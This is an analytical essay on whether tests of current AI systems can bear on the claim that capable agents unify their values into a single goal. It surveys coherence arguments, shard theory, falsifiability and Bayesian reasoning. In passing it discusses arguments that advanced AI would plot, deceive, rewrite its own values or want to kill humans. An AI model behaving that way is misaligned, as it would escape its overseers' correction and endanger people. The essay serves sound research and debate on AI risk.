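# Whether experiments on weaker AI systems can test the claim that coherence appears only above a capability threshold

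## The claim that capable agents will merge their values into one goal

The threshold claim is a hypothesis in AI safety research that an agent (a person, an animal, a machine or anything else that chooses actions) with many values, each active only in some situations, will merge them into one consistent goal once it becomes capable enough. Defenders of the claim say that people and current AI systems have not done this because they are below the threshold. The claim matters for safety because a very capable agent that pursued one goal everywhere would probably be better than people at achieving it, and the goal might conflict with human goals. The claim is hard to test because every system that researchers can now study is below the supposed threshold.

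The underlying dispute is about what advanced AI will be like. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, framed an interview with the researcher Quintin Pope around whether superhuman AI will look like ruthless optimisation of a single measure of value or like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". People who expect the former usually reason from decision theory, while those who expect the latter usually reason from the example of human beings.

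### Expected utility and the money pump

Decision theory describes what an agent values with a utility function, u, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes o, of the probability of the outcome given the action times its utility:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

An expected utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility according to one fixed scale of value. For example, an action with an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent would pick it over an action certain to lead to an outcome worth 4.

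Why should a real agent behave like that? One answer, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) sets out for mathematicians new to the field, comes from "coherence theorems", which derive utility maximisation from axioms about preferences. The classical one is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

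- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and some third lottery Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

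An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. The theorem by itself is no reason to think that any actual agent will satisfy them. Writers argue that agents will by using the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with inconsistent preferences with a sure loss, even though each trade is acceptable to it.

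Suppose an agent owns a mug and ten dollars. It prefers a mug to a lamp, a lamp to a clock, and a clock to a mug, and it will pay a cent to swap an item for one it prefers. A trader offers the clock for the mug and a cent, then the lamp for the clock and a cent, then the mug for the lamp and a cent. The agent accepts all three offers and ends with its original mug and $9.97. Its preferences have not changed, so the trader can start again, and after 333 rounds the agent has its mug and one cent. No utility function could produce these choices, because it would need u(mug) > u(lamp) > u(clock) > u(mug), and no number is greater than itself.

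Inconsistent choices can waste resources even when no trader exploits them. An animal that kept undoing its own work would waste food and time, and a training process that scores an AI system on its results would give such behaviour lower scores. This is the basis for inferring that capable agents become consistent. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an Arbital article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes this inference with some care. It argues that if a violation of coherence is so easy to compute that people could predict it, then optimisation that is strong and general enough should eliminate it. People should therefore not expect to foresee any particular inconsistency in a highly optimised agent. The argument thus included a condition on the strength of optimisation from the start.

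The step has a gap, though, at the axiom of completeness, because an agent can lack a preference between two options without finding them equally good. Someone who cannot choose between a violin and a trip to see a sister may still be unable to choose when the seller adds a dollar to the trip. If the two were exactly equal in value, the extra dollar would make the trip better. A trader might try to exploit such an agent by getting it to trade the trip plus a dollar for the violin, and then the violin for the trip alone. The agent can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If its definite preferences contain no cycles and it can foresee the trades on offer, this rule never requires it to act against a preference. The agent then loses nothing to the money pump, even though it is not an expected utility maximiser.

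Limited computing power is a further obstacle. *Math for AI safety* describes the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback, since updating beliefs exactly takes a great deal of computation and the number of possible courses of events grows exponentially. Any physical agent can only approximate the ideal.

### A force and not a theorem

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection. He argues that we learn nothing about what an advanced AI will do from the conclusion that it will maximise expected utility, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, let h be everything that has happened so far, and let u(h, a) equal 1 if a is the action the agent in fact takes after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises this function perfectly whatever it does, even if it is a robot that lies twitching on the floor. Similarly,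 an observer can't conclude that a traveller is inconsistent because they pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home, since they may have wanted a stay in Paris.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the construction but denies that it defeats the argument. Grace argues that coherence matters if it makes some behaviours more likely, even if it rules none out. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on its actual preferences, not on those an observer could read into its behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to go to a mountain or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple stops arguing.

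Grace also gives a more practical example, in which an assistant program buys a gym membership for its owner. It agrees to a plan at $5 a week, upgrades to one at $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and cannot use the morning classes. If the program really values the membership, the better membership and the owner's money, but weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, it is giving away money for nothing, even though one could invent a utility function that ranks this exact sequence highest. Since it prefers money to nothing, it has a reason, by its own standards, to change.

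On Grace's account, coherence arguments describe a force, here called "coherence pressure". It can act through the agent, which has an incentive to reform its own preferences; through designers or selection processes, which favor agents that waste less; and through competition, in which consistent agents have an advantage. Grace works out only self-reform in detail and expects the others to resemble it. Grace guesses that a reformed agent will look much like its former self with less internal conflict. An agent that wavers between trading ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve, and is much less likely to end up with an unrelated desire, such as wanting to ride a dolphin.

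In an aside, Grace imagines an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. Grace notes that this agent faces no obvious internal pressure to change, because it is not inconsistent. A trader could sell it a red ball on Tuesday and buy the ball back for less on Wednesday, but the agent would have got what it paid for. The money-pump argument against cyclic preferences therefore does not apply in the same way to values that vary with the situation. Pressure could still come from outside, since an owner who would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball on any day has good reason to correct an assistant that pays $15 because it is Tuesday.

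Nobody knows how strong the force toward coherence is, as Grace acknowledges. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. Many people still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. Grace warns against reading too much into this slowness, because computers have quickly done things that took evolution far longer, and because how hard it is to become more coherent depends on the machinery an agent has for doing so. Grace says the force acts on agents with "machinery for noticing their incoherence, caring about it, and making changes", or on agents whose makers have it. The claim that coherence appears only above a capability threshold needs just one further assumption, that this machinery does little until an agent is very capable.

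### Shards and the human counterexample

The rival picture comes mostly from shard theory, which Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of how human values form. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some situations and not in others. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, uses friendship as an example. A person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward circuitry responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts it credits for the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. After enough such events, the person has a lasting tendency, active around friends, to choose what makes them smile.

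The process starts early in life. *Shard Theory*, a later explanation of the idea, retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab a juice pouch in front of it, then to move around until a pouch comes into view, and later to keep track of where a pouch might be. These habits all lead to the same reward, and together they come to look like valuing juice. When several shards are active at once, each in effect bids for the plans that used to lead to its own kind of reward. Neuroscientists describe the lamprey, a jawless fish, in similar terms, with separate brain regions bidding to flee, feed or mate and a structure called the striatum letting the strongest bid through to the muscles. Since developers often train AI systems by reinforcement too, the same account might apply to those systems.

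On this view, the weight of each value shifts with the situation, so there is no obvious way to combine the agent's values into one utility function.

In *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), the pseudonymous writer DragonGod turned this into an argument against the usual assumptions of AI safety research. DragonGod calls a system strongly coherent if its decisions are well described as approximately maximising the expected value of "a single fixed utility function over states". The restriction to states is meant to answer Shah's objection. In the discussion of a companion post, *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?*, DragonGod explains that defining the function over an agent's whole history would make the definition useless, because everything would count as a maximiser.

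DragonGod argues that humans and other animals are not strongly coherent, since nobody can predict their behaviour well by assuming that they have unchangeable final goals. Yet they are the best examples of intelligence that nature has produced. DragonGod also argues from evolution. Natural selection favours only the spread of an organism's genes, and fear, play, friendship and love all helped with that. But people value friendship for itself, not as a means to reproduction. Selection for a single criterion thus produced creatures with many separate values, as one would expect from shard theory. DragonGod concludes that strong coherence may be "anti-natural" to general intelligence, but calls the whole post low-confidence speculation.

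The human example shows that general intelligence can exist without a single goal, at least up to the human level, so anyone who holds that intelligence itself unifies an agent's goals has to explain the exception. It is less clear whether this holds above that level, because all the animals in the argument came out of the same evolutionary process and none of them can rewrite its own motives at will.

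DragonGod accepts that people avoid strategies that are plainly worse than an available alternative, but holds that they do so while keeping their many values. The post quotes Turner, who describes utility as a measuring stick that keeps someone who cares about dogs and diamonds from throwing away resources that could have led to more of either. Using the stick does not give that person one utility function for every context. DragonGod also asks for evidence from studies of which environments select for coherence and how strongly, demonstrations of systems that become more coherent with longer training or greater scale, and inspection of the internals of game-playing agents such as AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II.

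### The reply from a threshold

A commenter under the post wrote that the environments that select for coherence are "called 'intelligent systems'". They argued that an agent made of shards, once trained to the lowest sufficient level of superintelligence, will see that it is a mess of context-dependent influences and refine them into something more like a utility function, because doing so will get it more of what it wants. The commenter rejected comparisons with existing minds because those minds cannot modify themselves, and asked that nobody test the point by experimenting on self-modifying systems.

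Two qualifications moderate this compact statement of the threshold claim. The commenter regards coherence as a matter of degree, since full coherence would take more computation than any real system has, and expects even a superintelligence to look exploitable to an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. The commenter also allows that the first superintelligent system produced by ordinary training may be hardly more coherent than a human, but sees no reason why it should stay that way.

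DragonGod answered that the reply is circular because it relies on the assumptions that strong coherence is the best arrangement for an agent and that an agent with changeable values would want to replace them with a fixed goal. DragonGod would refuse a pill that turned people into expected utility maximisers, and asked why evolution did not produce maximisers if they do better.

The charge is fair but limited. An agent that notices it is wasting resources has a reason to stop, but it can do so by removing a few cycles from its preferences, as Turner's lover of dogs and diamonds does, and still keep values that depend on the situation. The commenter needs a further premise to conclude that the agent will end up with a single goal. The question about evolution is weaker, because the commenter's mechanism is self-modification, which natural selection did not give to animals. The pill example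 also shows less than DragonGod suggests. Most people would refuse to swap all their values for a simple goal, but it is harder to say whether they would refuse to have their existing values put in order with nothing they care about left out, which is closer to what the commenter had in mind. Much depends on whether such an ordering can preserve values whose weight changes with context. DragonGod thinks it cannot, even after unlimited reflection.

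Other readers described how a single goal could arise without any existing agent merging its values. One suggested that humans never became coherent agents because a species clever enough for industrial civilisation can take the shorter route of building a machine more coherent than itself. Another pointed out that agents with changeable values might build separate optimisers with fixed goals without modifying their own minds. In both cases, the threshold is the ability to build such a system.

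### Three meanings of coherence

People on both sides of this dispute use the word "coherence" for properties that can come apart.

Preference coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one stable ranking. The owner of the mug lacks it. An experimenter can measure coherence by offering an agent many pairs of options and looking for cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

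Goal unification is the merging of several situation-dependent values into a single goal that governs behaviour in all situations. It requires more than consistent preferences in one test, since the agent with the Tuesday price would pass a test of preference coherence on any given day while its values still differed from one day to the next. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because the date is part of the state of the world and an observer could include it in the utility function. In practice, an agent's values count as unified if one goal, stated without a long list of special cases, predicts what the agent does in situations that have little in common.

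Consistency over long tasks or repeated attempts is a matter of performance. A system may go off course halfway through a long job, or give a different wrong answer each time someone asks the same question. Researchers measure this in AI models by separating the error that varies between attempts from the error that stays the same. The share that comes from variation is the model's error-incoherence. An agent with a single goal could do badly on this measure because it is clumsy, while a thermostat does very well even though it never had several values to merge. *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an essay that compares the intelligence and coherence of many kinds of entity, includes a graph with a thermostat in its highly coherent, unintelligent corner. A commenter objected that on this usage any simple reflex counts as highly coherent.

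The threshold claim is about an agent's values merging into one goal. In the commenter's scenario, the agent starts with many influences on its decisions and ends with something close to one function. DragonGod denies that this will happen but agrees that capable agents avoid plainly wasteful choices, so both sides can expect preferences to become more coherent as capability rises. A finding that larger models have fewer cycles in their preferences, or that their errors vary less between attempts, is relevant to the claim only if another argument connects those properties to the merging of values.

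## What the claim predicts about systems below the threshold

Two people who both accept the threshold claim may expect quite different things from the AI systems that exist now. One may expect no sign of goal unification until some future model has it completely, while the other expects faint signs already. An experiment on weak systems can prove the second person wrong much more easily than the first. It therefore helps to separate four versions of the claim:

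- No warning: unification comes suddenly, at a level of capability that nobody has specified, and without a precursor, meaning a measurable change that occurs before the main one.
- Stated level: unification comes suddenly, at a level that the claim's defenders name in advance.
- Gradual pressure: coherence pressure grows steadily with capability, but its effects become large only late.
- Named cause: unification happens once an agent has some particular feature, such as the ability to modify itself. Capable agents tend to have the feature and weak ones tend to lack it.

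### What each version rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Popper (1957), in *Science*, traces the idea to Vienna in 1919, when he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler immediately attributed it to feelings of inferiority, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that any behaviour would fit such a theory. A man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save one could both be acting from feelings of inferiority. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun should look slightly out of place during an eclipse, so photographs without that shift would have refuted it. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that the more a theory rules out, the more testable it is.

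The no-warning version rules out very few experimental results. If researchers test every model up to today's best and find that all of them keep separate values for separate situations, the threshold may lie higher up. If they find a model with a single goal, the threshold may lie just below that model. This version excludes only a gradual change, in which values merge a little more with each generation of models. That result would hardly trouble someone who believes in a threshold, since they could switch to the gradual-pressure version. And no result from below the threshold can distinguish the no-warning version from the view that values never unify, because both imply that weak systems will show no sign of unification.

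If a prediction does not state the capability level at which it applies, people can look at the same models and disagree about whether it should have come true yet. This happened with a related claim. *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, an online reassessment of Yudkowsky's arguments, notes that he expected many problems in controlling AI to appear after a "sharp capabilities gain", which had not come even though developers were already using AI heavily in AI research. A critic replied that this was no surprise, because the models still depended on people to keep the research going. Another participant had always found it completely implausible that an AI would improve itself within days or months, before anything comparable existed, and thought that trusting the older writings of Yudkowsky and his colleagues on this would have led to bad predictions. People now say that Yudkowsky and his colleagues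 never predicted this scenario and that their theory merely allowed for it, but the participant could not tell whether that was true.

Naming a level removes some of this freedom. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* ties a prediction about motives to "STEM-level AGI", roughly an AI with general ability in science and engineering. It argues that, without breakthroughs in alignment, such systems will by default want to kill all humans if they can, provided that they understand their situation and do not value human survival as an end. A threshold claim in the same form would fail if researchers found a system below the level that already has a single goal, or one above it that still has many. Weaker systems can provide only the first kind of counterexample, which few people expect, so most of the risk of refutation comes once AI reaches the level. Defenders would also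 have to say beforehand which tasks a system must be able to do to count as having reached it.

The gradual version can be tested much earlier, but how much earlier depends on the shape of the growth. Suppose that capability has ten levels, and that the share of an agent's decisions governed by one overarching goal doubles at each level until it reaches 100% at the tenth. At the fifth level the share is about 3%. A test that can detect only shares above 10% will show nothing until the seventh level, where the share is 12.5%. A more sensitive test could refute this version at the fifth. A defender who commits to a curve therefore risks being refuted, while one who says only that the effects come late can attribute any flat result to an insensitive test.

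Researchers can test the named-cause version without waiting for capability to rise, if they can give the cause to a weak system. The commenter who answered DragonGod gave self-modification as the cause, and researchers can let a small program rewrite its own values. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) offers a way to judge whether such an experiment is relevant. It imagines two people who disagree about whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model of the flight can be inaccurate in many respects and still help them, but it must let the Moon move. Similarly, an experiment on self-modification needs an agent whose values conflict, that loses something because of the conflict, and that can notice the loss and change the values. These are close to Grace's conditions for the force towards coherence. If an agent lacks one of them,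 its failure to unify its values is not evidence against the claim.

If a weak agent with the added feature did merge its values, the mechanism would be real, but capable agents might still never acquire it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that researchers can study intermediate mechanisms without observing the final outcome, as long as they state the limits of that evidence. Safety also limits testing. Kovarik and colleagues point out that even indirect evidence about the dangers of powerful AI typically requires building powerful AI. Adding one feature to a weak system seems to avoid this problem, unless that feature is what makes a system powerful.

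### Yes-or-no properties with continuous causes

Gradual trends can give warning of a sudden change. Rohin Shah made this point in an online exchange about whether general intelligence is all or nothing. Shah agreed that one part of it is, "universality", which the other participant described as the ability to adapt to new environments and fields without outside correction. But Shah expected fairly continuous trends underneath, for example in how complex and general a system's learned rules of thumb are, and thought a system becomes universal when those trends pass some point. Shah therefore expected no jump in capability at that point, and thought that people could work on the problems of universal systems beforehand.

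The same could be true of values. Suppose an agent has several values with different weights, and the strongest determines what it does in every situation once it outweighs all the others combined. Over five generations of models, that value's share of the total weight rises from 35% to 55% in equal steps. A test of whether one goal governs everything would return "no" for the first four generations and "yes" for the fifth, while measurements of the weights would show a steady rise. Anyone who defends the no-warning version of the claim has to hold that no such quantity exists, or that nobody could measure it in time.

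The other participant gave a reason to expect the trend itself to break. Once a system can build new ideas on its own ideas, it no longer has to wait for outside corrections, and its progress may speed up sharply. Shah accepted that a new feedback loop could start at that point, but saw no clear reason to expect it to be much more powerful than existing loops, such as AI research producing better AI that then helps with the research. For values, the corresponding loop would be an agent that rewrites its motives and so becomes better at rewriting them. Measurements from before that loop began could be a poor guide to what came after.

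The AI researcher Richard Ngo had a similar disagreement with Yudkowsky in a published conversation in late 2021. Yudkowsky argued that systems often contain threshold functions as well as smooth ones, and that people imagine one smooth function only because they do not know the details. Ngo replied that AI's effects on the world should be fairly smooth, because people will fill in for whatever AI cannot yet do. His argument is reasonable for the economy, but people cannot fill gaps in an agent's motives in the same way. A continuous cause also does not guarantee a useful warning, because a researcher has to know before the change which quantity to watch and how to project it forward.

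### How much a negative result should change anyone's mind

Suppose that researchers test a range of weak systems and none shows goal unification. Bayes' rule gives the effect that this should have on a person's beliefs. For two rival hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and an observation E, the rule in its odds form is:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The left side is the odds between the hypotheses after the observation, and the first ratio on the right is the odds before it. The last ratio is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if H₁ is true divided by its probability if H₂ is true. When it equals 1, the observation doesn't change the odds.

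Suppose someone assigns a probability of one third to each of three views: that unification appears without warning somewhere above the tested range, that pressure toward unification grows gradually, and that unification never happens. Suppose also that the test never falsely reports unification. A negative result is then certain under the first and third views, so it doesn't change their odds relative to each other. If pressure grows gradually, a decent test would probably have detected something, so suppose the probability of a negative result is 0.2. Dividing 1, 0.2 and 1 by their sum gives the three views updated probabilities of about 45%, 9% and 45%.

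Gradual pressure has lost most of its probability, while the no-warning version and the view that unification never happens have each gained twelve points. A defender of the threshold claim could truthfully cite the first gain and a sceptic the second. But the probability of a threshold of either kind has fallen from 67% to 55%, entirely because of the drop in the gradual version, which made a prediction that the experiment could contradict.

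Defenders of a sudden change can make their view more testable without naming an exact threshold by saying how likely they think each level is. Suppose someone gives 50% to "never" and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten capability levels, so that each has a 5% chance of being the threshold. AI systems then pass five levels, and a perfect test finds no unification. The five remaining levels had a combined probability of 25%, and "never" had 50%, so the probability of a threshold falls from 50% to 25/75, or one third.

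Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, posed a problem of the same form to students. A letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to one third. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* solves the problem by adding two imaginary, locked drawers to stand for everywhere else the letter could be. The same method works for capability, with ten imaginary levels standing for "never". After five real levels have gone by, fifteen equally likely places remain, of which five are real.

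Meanwhile, the chance that the next level is the threshold has risen from one in twenty to one in fifteen. Falk and colleagues compare this to police searching a neighbourhood house by house for an escaped prisoner. As the search goes on, the police should become less confident that the prisoner is in the neighbourhood but more alert at each new door. Similarly, a person can become more sceptical of the threshold claim with each generation of AI and more nervous about the next one without contradicting themselves.

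This arithmetic doesn't affect someone who places any possible threshold above the tested range. If a person gives 50% to "never" and 10% to each of levels six to ten, finding no unification at the first five levels leaves the chance of a threshold at one half. This can be reasonable when there is an independent argument for a high threshold. But if level six also passes without unification, the probability of a threshold must fall to 40/90, or 44%. A person who instead moves the whole 50% up to levels seven to eleven has ignored the evidence. Failed tests also can't lower the probability of a threshold for someone who is certain that one exists. Falk and colleagues discuss Sherlock Holmes, who is sure that one of six plaster busts conceals a pearl, so each empty bust makes him think the remaining ones are more likely to hold it.

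The ten equal steps are a convenience, because nobody has a scale that measures capability in such steps. The estimate depends heavily on how many steps AI is thought to have passed. Someone who thinks it has passed two of the ten should put the chance of a threshold at 44%, while someone who thinks it has passed eight should put it at 17%.

The test's sensitivity also matters. Suppose researchers examine only the system at level five, using a test that detects unification 40% of the time when it is present. If there is a threshold on the scale, there is a 50% chance that this system has already crossed it, and if it has, a 60% chance that the test misses the unification. The probability of a negative result, given a threshold, is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a perfect test. A negative result lowers the person's belief in a threshold from 50% to 44%, whereas a negative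 result from a perfect test would lower it to 33%. Repeating the test on more systems may not help much if it misses unification for the same reason each time, for example because it covers only choices to which the system's goal is irrelevant.

### Blaming the measure

When a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem thought that in physics the experiment alone could never show which. His example in *Physical Theory and Experiment* is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with other assumptions, the theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem held that this showed a mistake somewhere in Newton's system, which could have been in the idea of projectiles or in an assumption about how water acts on them. He compares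 the physicist to a doctor, who can't take a patient apart as a watchmaker would a watch and must find the illness from its effects on the whole body.

Experiments on coherence rest on many such auxiliary assumptions. A study that finds no rise in goal unification from small models to large ones counts against gradual pressure only if the test measures the models' values and not just their habits of wording, if the larger models are more capable in the relevant respect, and if their developers have not trained the effect away. Language models must also be the right kind of system to test, which some defenders of the claim deny. Defenders can save their hypothesis by rejecting any one of these assumptions. Critics can likewise attribute a rise in coherence to the questions or the training data.

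A theory can always be saved by adding an assumption after the fact, but Popper thought that doing so lowers its scientific standing. Duhem's point shows that such rescues can't be banned outright, because sometimes the instrument really is at fault. The excuse should be judged by whether it has testable consequences of its own. Suppose a defender says that a questionnaire failed because it recorded only what the model had learned to say. Then the same model should show a single goal when it has real resources to allocate across unrelated tasks. If the defender commits to that before anyone runs the second experiment, one risky prediction has replaced another. Without a further prediction, the defender has retreated to the no-warning version of the claim.

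### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, November 2025) makes a charge of this kind against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. The book argues that AIs trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences alien to ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues, who are co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence, but they insist that predictions are credible only if they follow from a theory with evidence behind it. They write that a theory of deep learning with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare the book's distrust of friendly AI behaviour to suspecting that a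 colleague who brings cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is logically possible but which they think nobody should believe without specific evidence.

Their criticism is aimed at a theory of what AIs will want, rather than at the claim that an AI's values will merge. Still, it applies unchanged to the version of the threshold claim in which coherence appears without warning. It is much weaker against someone who has specified a capability level, a curve or a cause.

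A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay objected that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, not empirical. There are reasons to think that some behaviours will not appear, or will be easy to suppress, until systems are very capable. If an argument shows that a future system would pose a risk, the commenter wrote, it is silly to answer that there is no empirical evidence yet. The commenter is right that an argument can show a risk before there is empirical evidence of it. An engineer can work out that a bridge will collapse under a load that no lorry has yet carried. The money-pump argument similarly shows what would happen to an agent with cyclic preferences, whether or not anyone has built one.

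Such an argument also needs true premises, and one of them is usually that the future system will be the kind of thing the argument describes. In another of their 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed Yudkowsky's early work on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more intelligent. AI had since become much more capable mainly because developers used more computing power. Yudkowsky maintained that the old argument had not been wrong, because it concerned what happens once an AI is advanced enough, and other things had happened first. He distinguished a wrong argument about the right subject from a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo pointed out that forecasts rest on an unstated premise that nothing else will make the argument irrelevant, and that if this premise is false, so is the forecast. Yudkowsky agreed. The arguments for goal unification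 rest on the same premise, and experiments on present systems can provide evidence about it even when they cannot test what happens above the threshold.

People who complain that a claim is unfalsifiable may mean that nobody can test it now, that it is false, or that there is no reason to believe it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public figures' arguments about AI risk into premises, shows how easily people confuse these meanings. In its reconstruction, the investor Marc Andreessen starts from the premise that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation. He adds that arguments for existential risk contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI that could destroy the world and yet be derailed by a bug in its code. He concludes that the arguments are unfounded. This conclusion depends mostly on the alleged contradiction, because being untestable for now does not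 make a claim unfounded.

Popper did not infer that untestable claims are false. He thought that a pseudo-scientific theory may happen to be true, and that Freud and Adler had probably seen some important things correctly. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the processes behind extinction from AI, whether or not the risk is real. There is also a logical reason not to treat a lack of testability as evidence of falsehood. One clear case of unification would confirm the claim that it happens at some level and refute the claim that it never happens, but no finite number of negative results could refute the first claim or confirm the second. Results from below a no-warning threshold cannot favour either claim over the other, so someone who rejects the first because such results cannot test it has no better reason to accept the second.

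A claim that nobody can test today can still be very well supported. Astronomers predict that Halley's comet will next pass close to the sun in 2061, and people are right to believe them because the theory behind the prediction has succeeded in so many other cases. Barnett and colleagues set this standard, and defenders of the threshold claim can try to meet it. Ngo similarly asked Yudkowsky whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. The Moon landings show that minds which evolved for life on Earth can plan effectively towards a goal their ancestors never faced. But the engineers and astronauts still had friendships, fears and hobbies that no single goal explained, so the example is much stronger evidence for the power of general planning than for the merging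 of values.

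## A dispute over whether language models are evidence at all

Most experiments that could bear on the threshold claim use language models, which learn to predict text and then get further training to make them useful. Good experimental design won't help if language models are the wrong kind of system to study. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argued roughly that they are. Ruthenis, who works on agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason, was responding to people who had become more optimistic about AI after studying how language models work. Alex Turner, who co-created shard theory, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments.

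### The argument from two kinds of mind

Ruthenis argues from the example of people, who are very good at steering events towards their goals, and better at it the more intelligent they are. People can also plot and deceive, and their moral reasoning sometimes leads them a long way from their instincts. Groups whose values differ only slightly have often fought bitterly, as in the history of heresies. A mind of this kind that was more intelligent than any person might therefore have both the ability and the motive to destroy us. According to Ruthenis, the older warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as general as a person's, were always about this danger.

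The optimists point out that language models show no sign of a hidden planner. The models seem to react to each situation with learned habits, much like a collection of shards. Ruthenis agrees, but draws a different conclusion. The optimists assume that language models will develop into AGI, and infer that AGI will have no hidden planner either. Ruthenis assumes that AGI will be a humanlike mind that plots, and infers that language models will not develop into AGI. Both inferences are valid, so their shared observation can't show which assumption is right. If Ruthenis's assumption is right, the harmlessness of language models is no evidence about AGI.

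He also describes how the difference could become dangerous. A developer correctly concludes that present systems are safe, then finds something that limits their abilities and removes it with a small design change. The developer does not notice that the earlier conclusion depended on that limit, and so still believes the system is safe when it no longer is.

Ruthenis was writing mainly about plotting, but a defender of the threshold claim can use the same argument. If a language model is only a collection of shards, a test of its values can't show what an agent that reflects on its values would do with them. But the human example fits this use of the argument badly, because people, Ruthenis's only example of the dangerous kind of mind, plot and deceive without having merged their values into one goal. An AI could resemble us in every respect that worries him and still have many separate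 values.

The argument could also become circular. If a system must plot to count as an AGI, no harmless system can be a counterexample, however capable it is. Ruthenis needs a way to recognise an AGI without referring to its motives.

### Turner's test for analogies

Turner objected that the older warnings were about imagined systems that might never exist, whereas language models do exist. Ruthenis answered that the warnings are generalisations from humans, the only powerful general intelligences anyone knows of. Turner replied that people also tend to care about each other and not to destroy the world, so someone who generalised from those facts would reach a very different conclusion. Ruthenis thought this generalisation was weaker.

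Turner then proposed a test for such arguments, which is that an analogy is evidence only if both things share a causal mechanism that produces the outcome in question. Turner's example was an analog computer, which can simulate a spring because similar equations govern the two. In a simple case, a weight on a spring and the charge in an electric circuit obey these equations:

m x″ + c x′ + k x = 0

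L q″ + R q′ + q/C = 0

In the first equation, x is the distance of the weight from its resting point, x′ is its speed, x″ is its acceleration, m is its mass, c is the friction, and k is the stiffness of the spring. In the second, q is the charge, and L, R and C are properties of the circuit's components. If L, R and 1/C are in the same proportions as m, c and k, the charge will rise and fall exactly as the weight does. An engineer can therefore learn how the spring will move by watching the circuit, although the two look nothing alike.

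The analogy works only within limits. If the weight stretches the spring so far that the metal deforms, the first equation no longer holds, and the circuit no longer predicts what the spring does. More measurements of the circuit would not reveal this, so the engineer has to know something about springs. Similarly, a mechanism that weak and strong AI systems share supports extrapolation from one to the other only as far as the mechanism keeps working the same way.

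Shard theory proposes a mechanism. Brains and artificial neural networks both start out more or less random and learn through many small adjustments, driven by prediction and reward, and Turner holds that this produces habits tied to particular situations in both. Turner could not identify a corresponding mechanism in Ruthenis's inference from humans to AGI, and asked how anyone knows that a future AI will have goals that link up across situations, so that it reliably pursues them over time. A defender of goal unification has to answer almost the same question.

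Turner's own inference has to pass the test too. The shared mechanism explains how an agent gets its values, but not what the agent does with them once it can think about them. Ruthenis said in the same discussion that shard theory applies to both humans and AGIs but leaves out part of what makes them generally intelligent. The missing part could be reflection, since people notice conflicts among their values and try to resolve them. But reflection doesn't bring people close to having a single goal. Anyone who expects it to bring an AI closer should say what would make the difference, such as an ability to edit its own values.

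Ruthenis replied to Turner that nobody can say whether the shard view or the classical view is correct until researchers have studied an actual AGI or found a formal theory of how one thinks. He argued that the two sides have about the same amount of evidence. One side generalises from language models and the other from humans, and neither has a rigorous theory.

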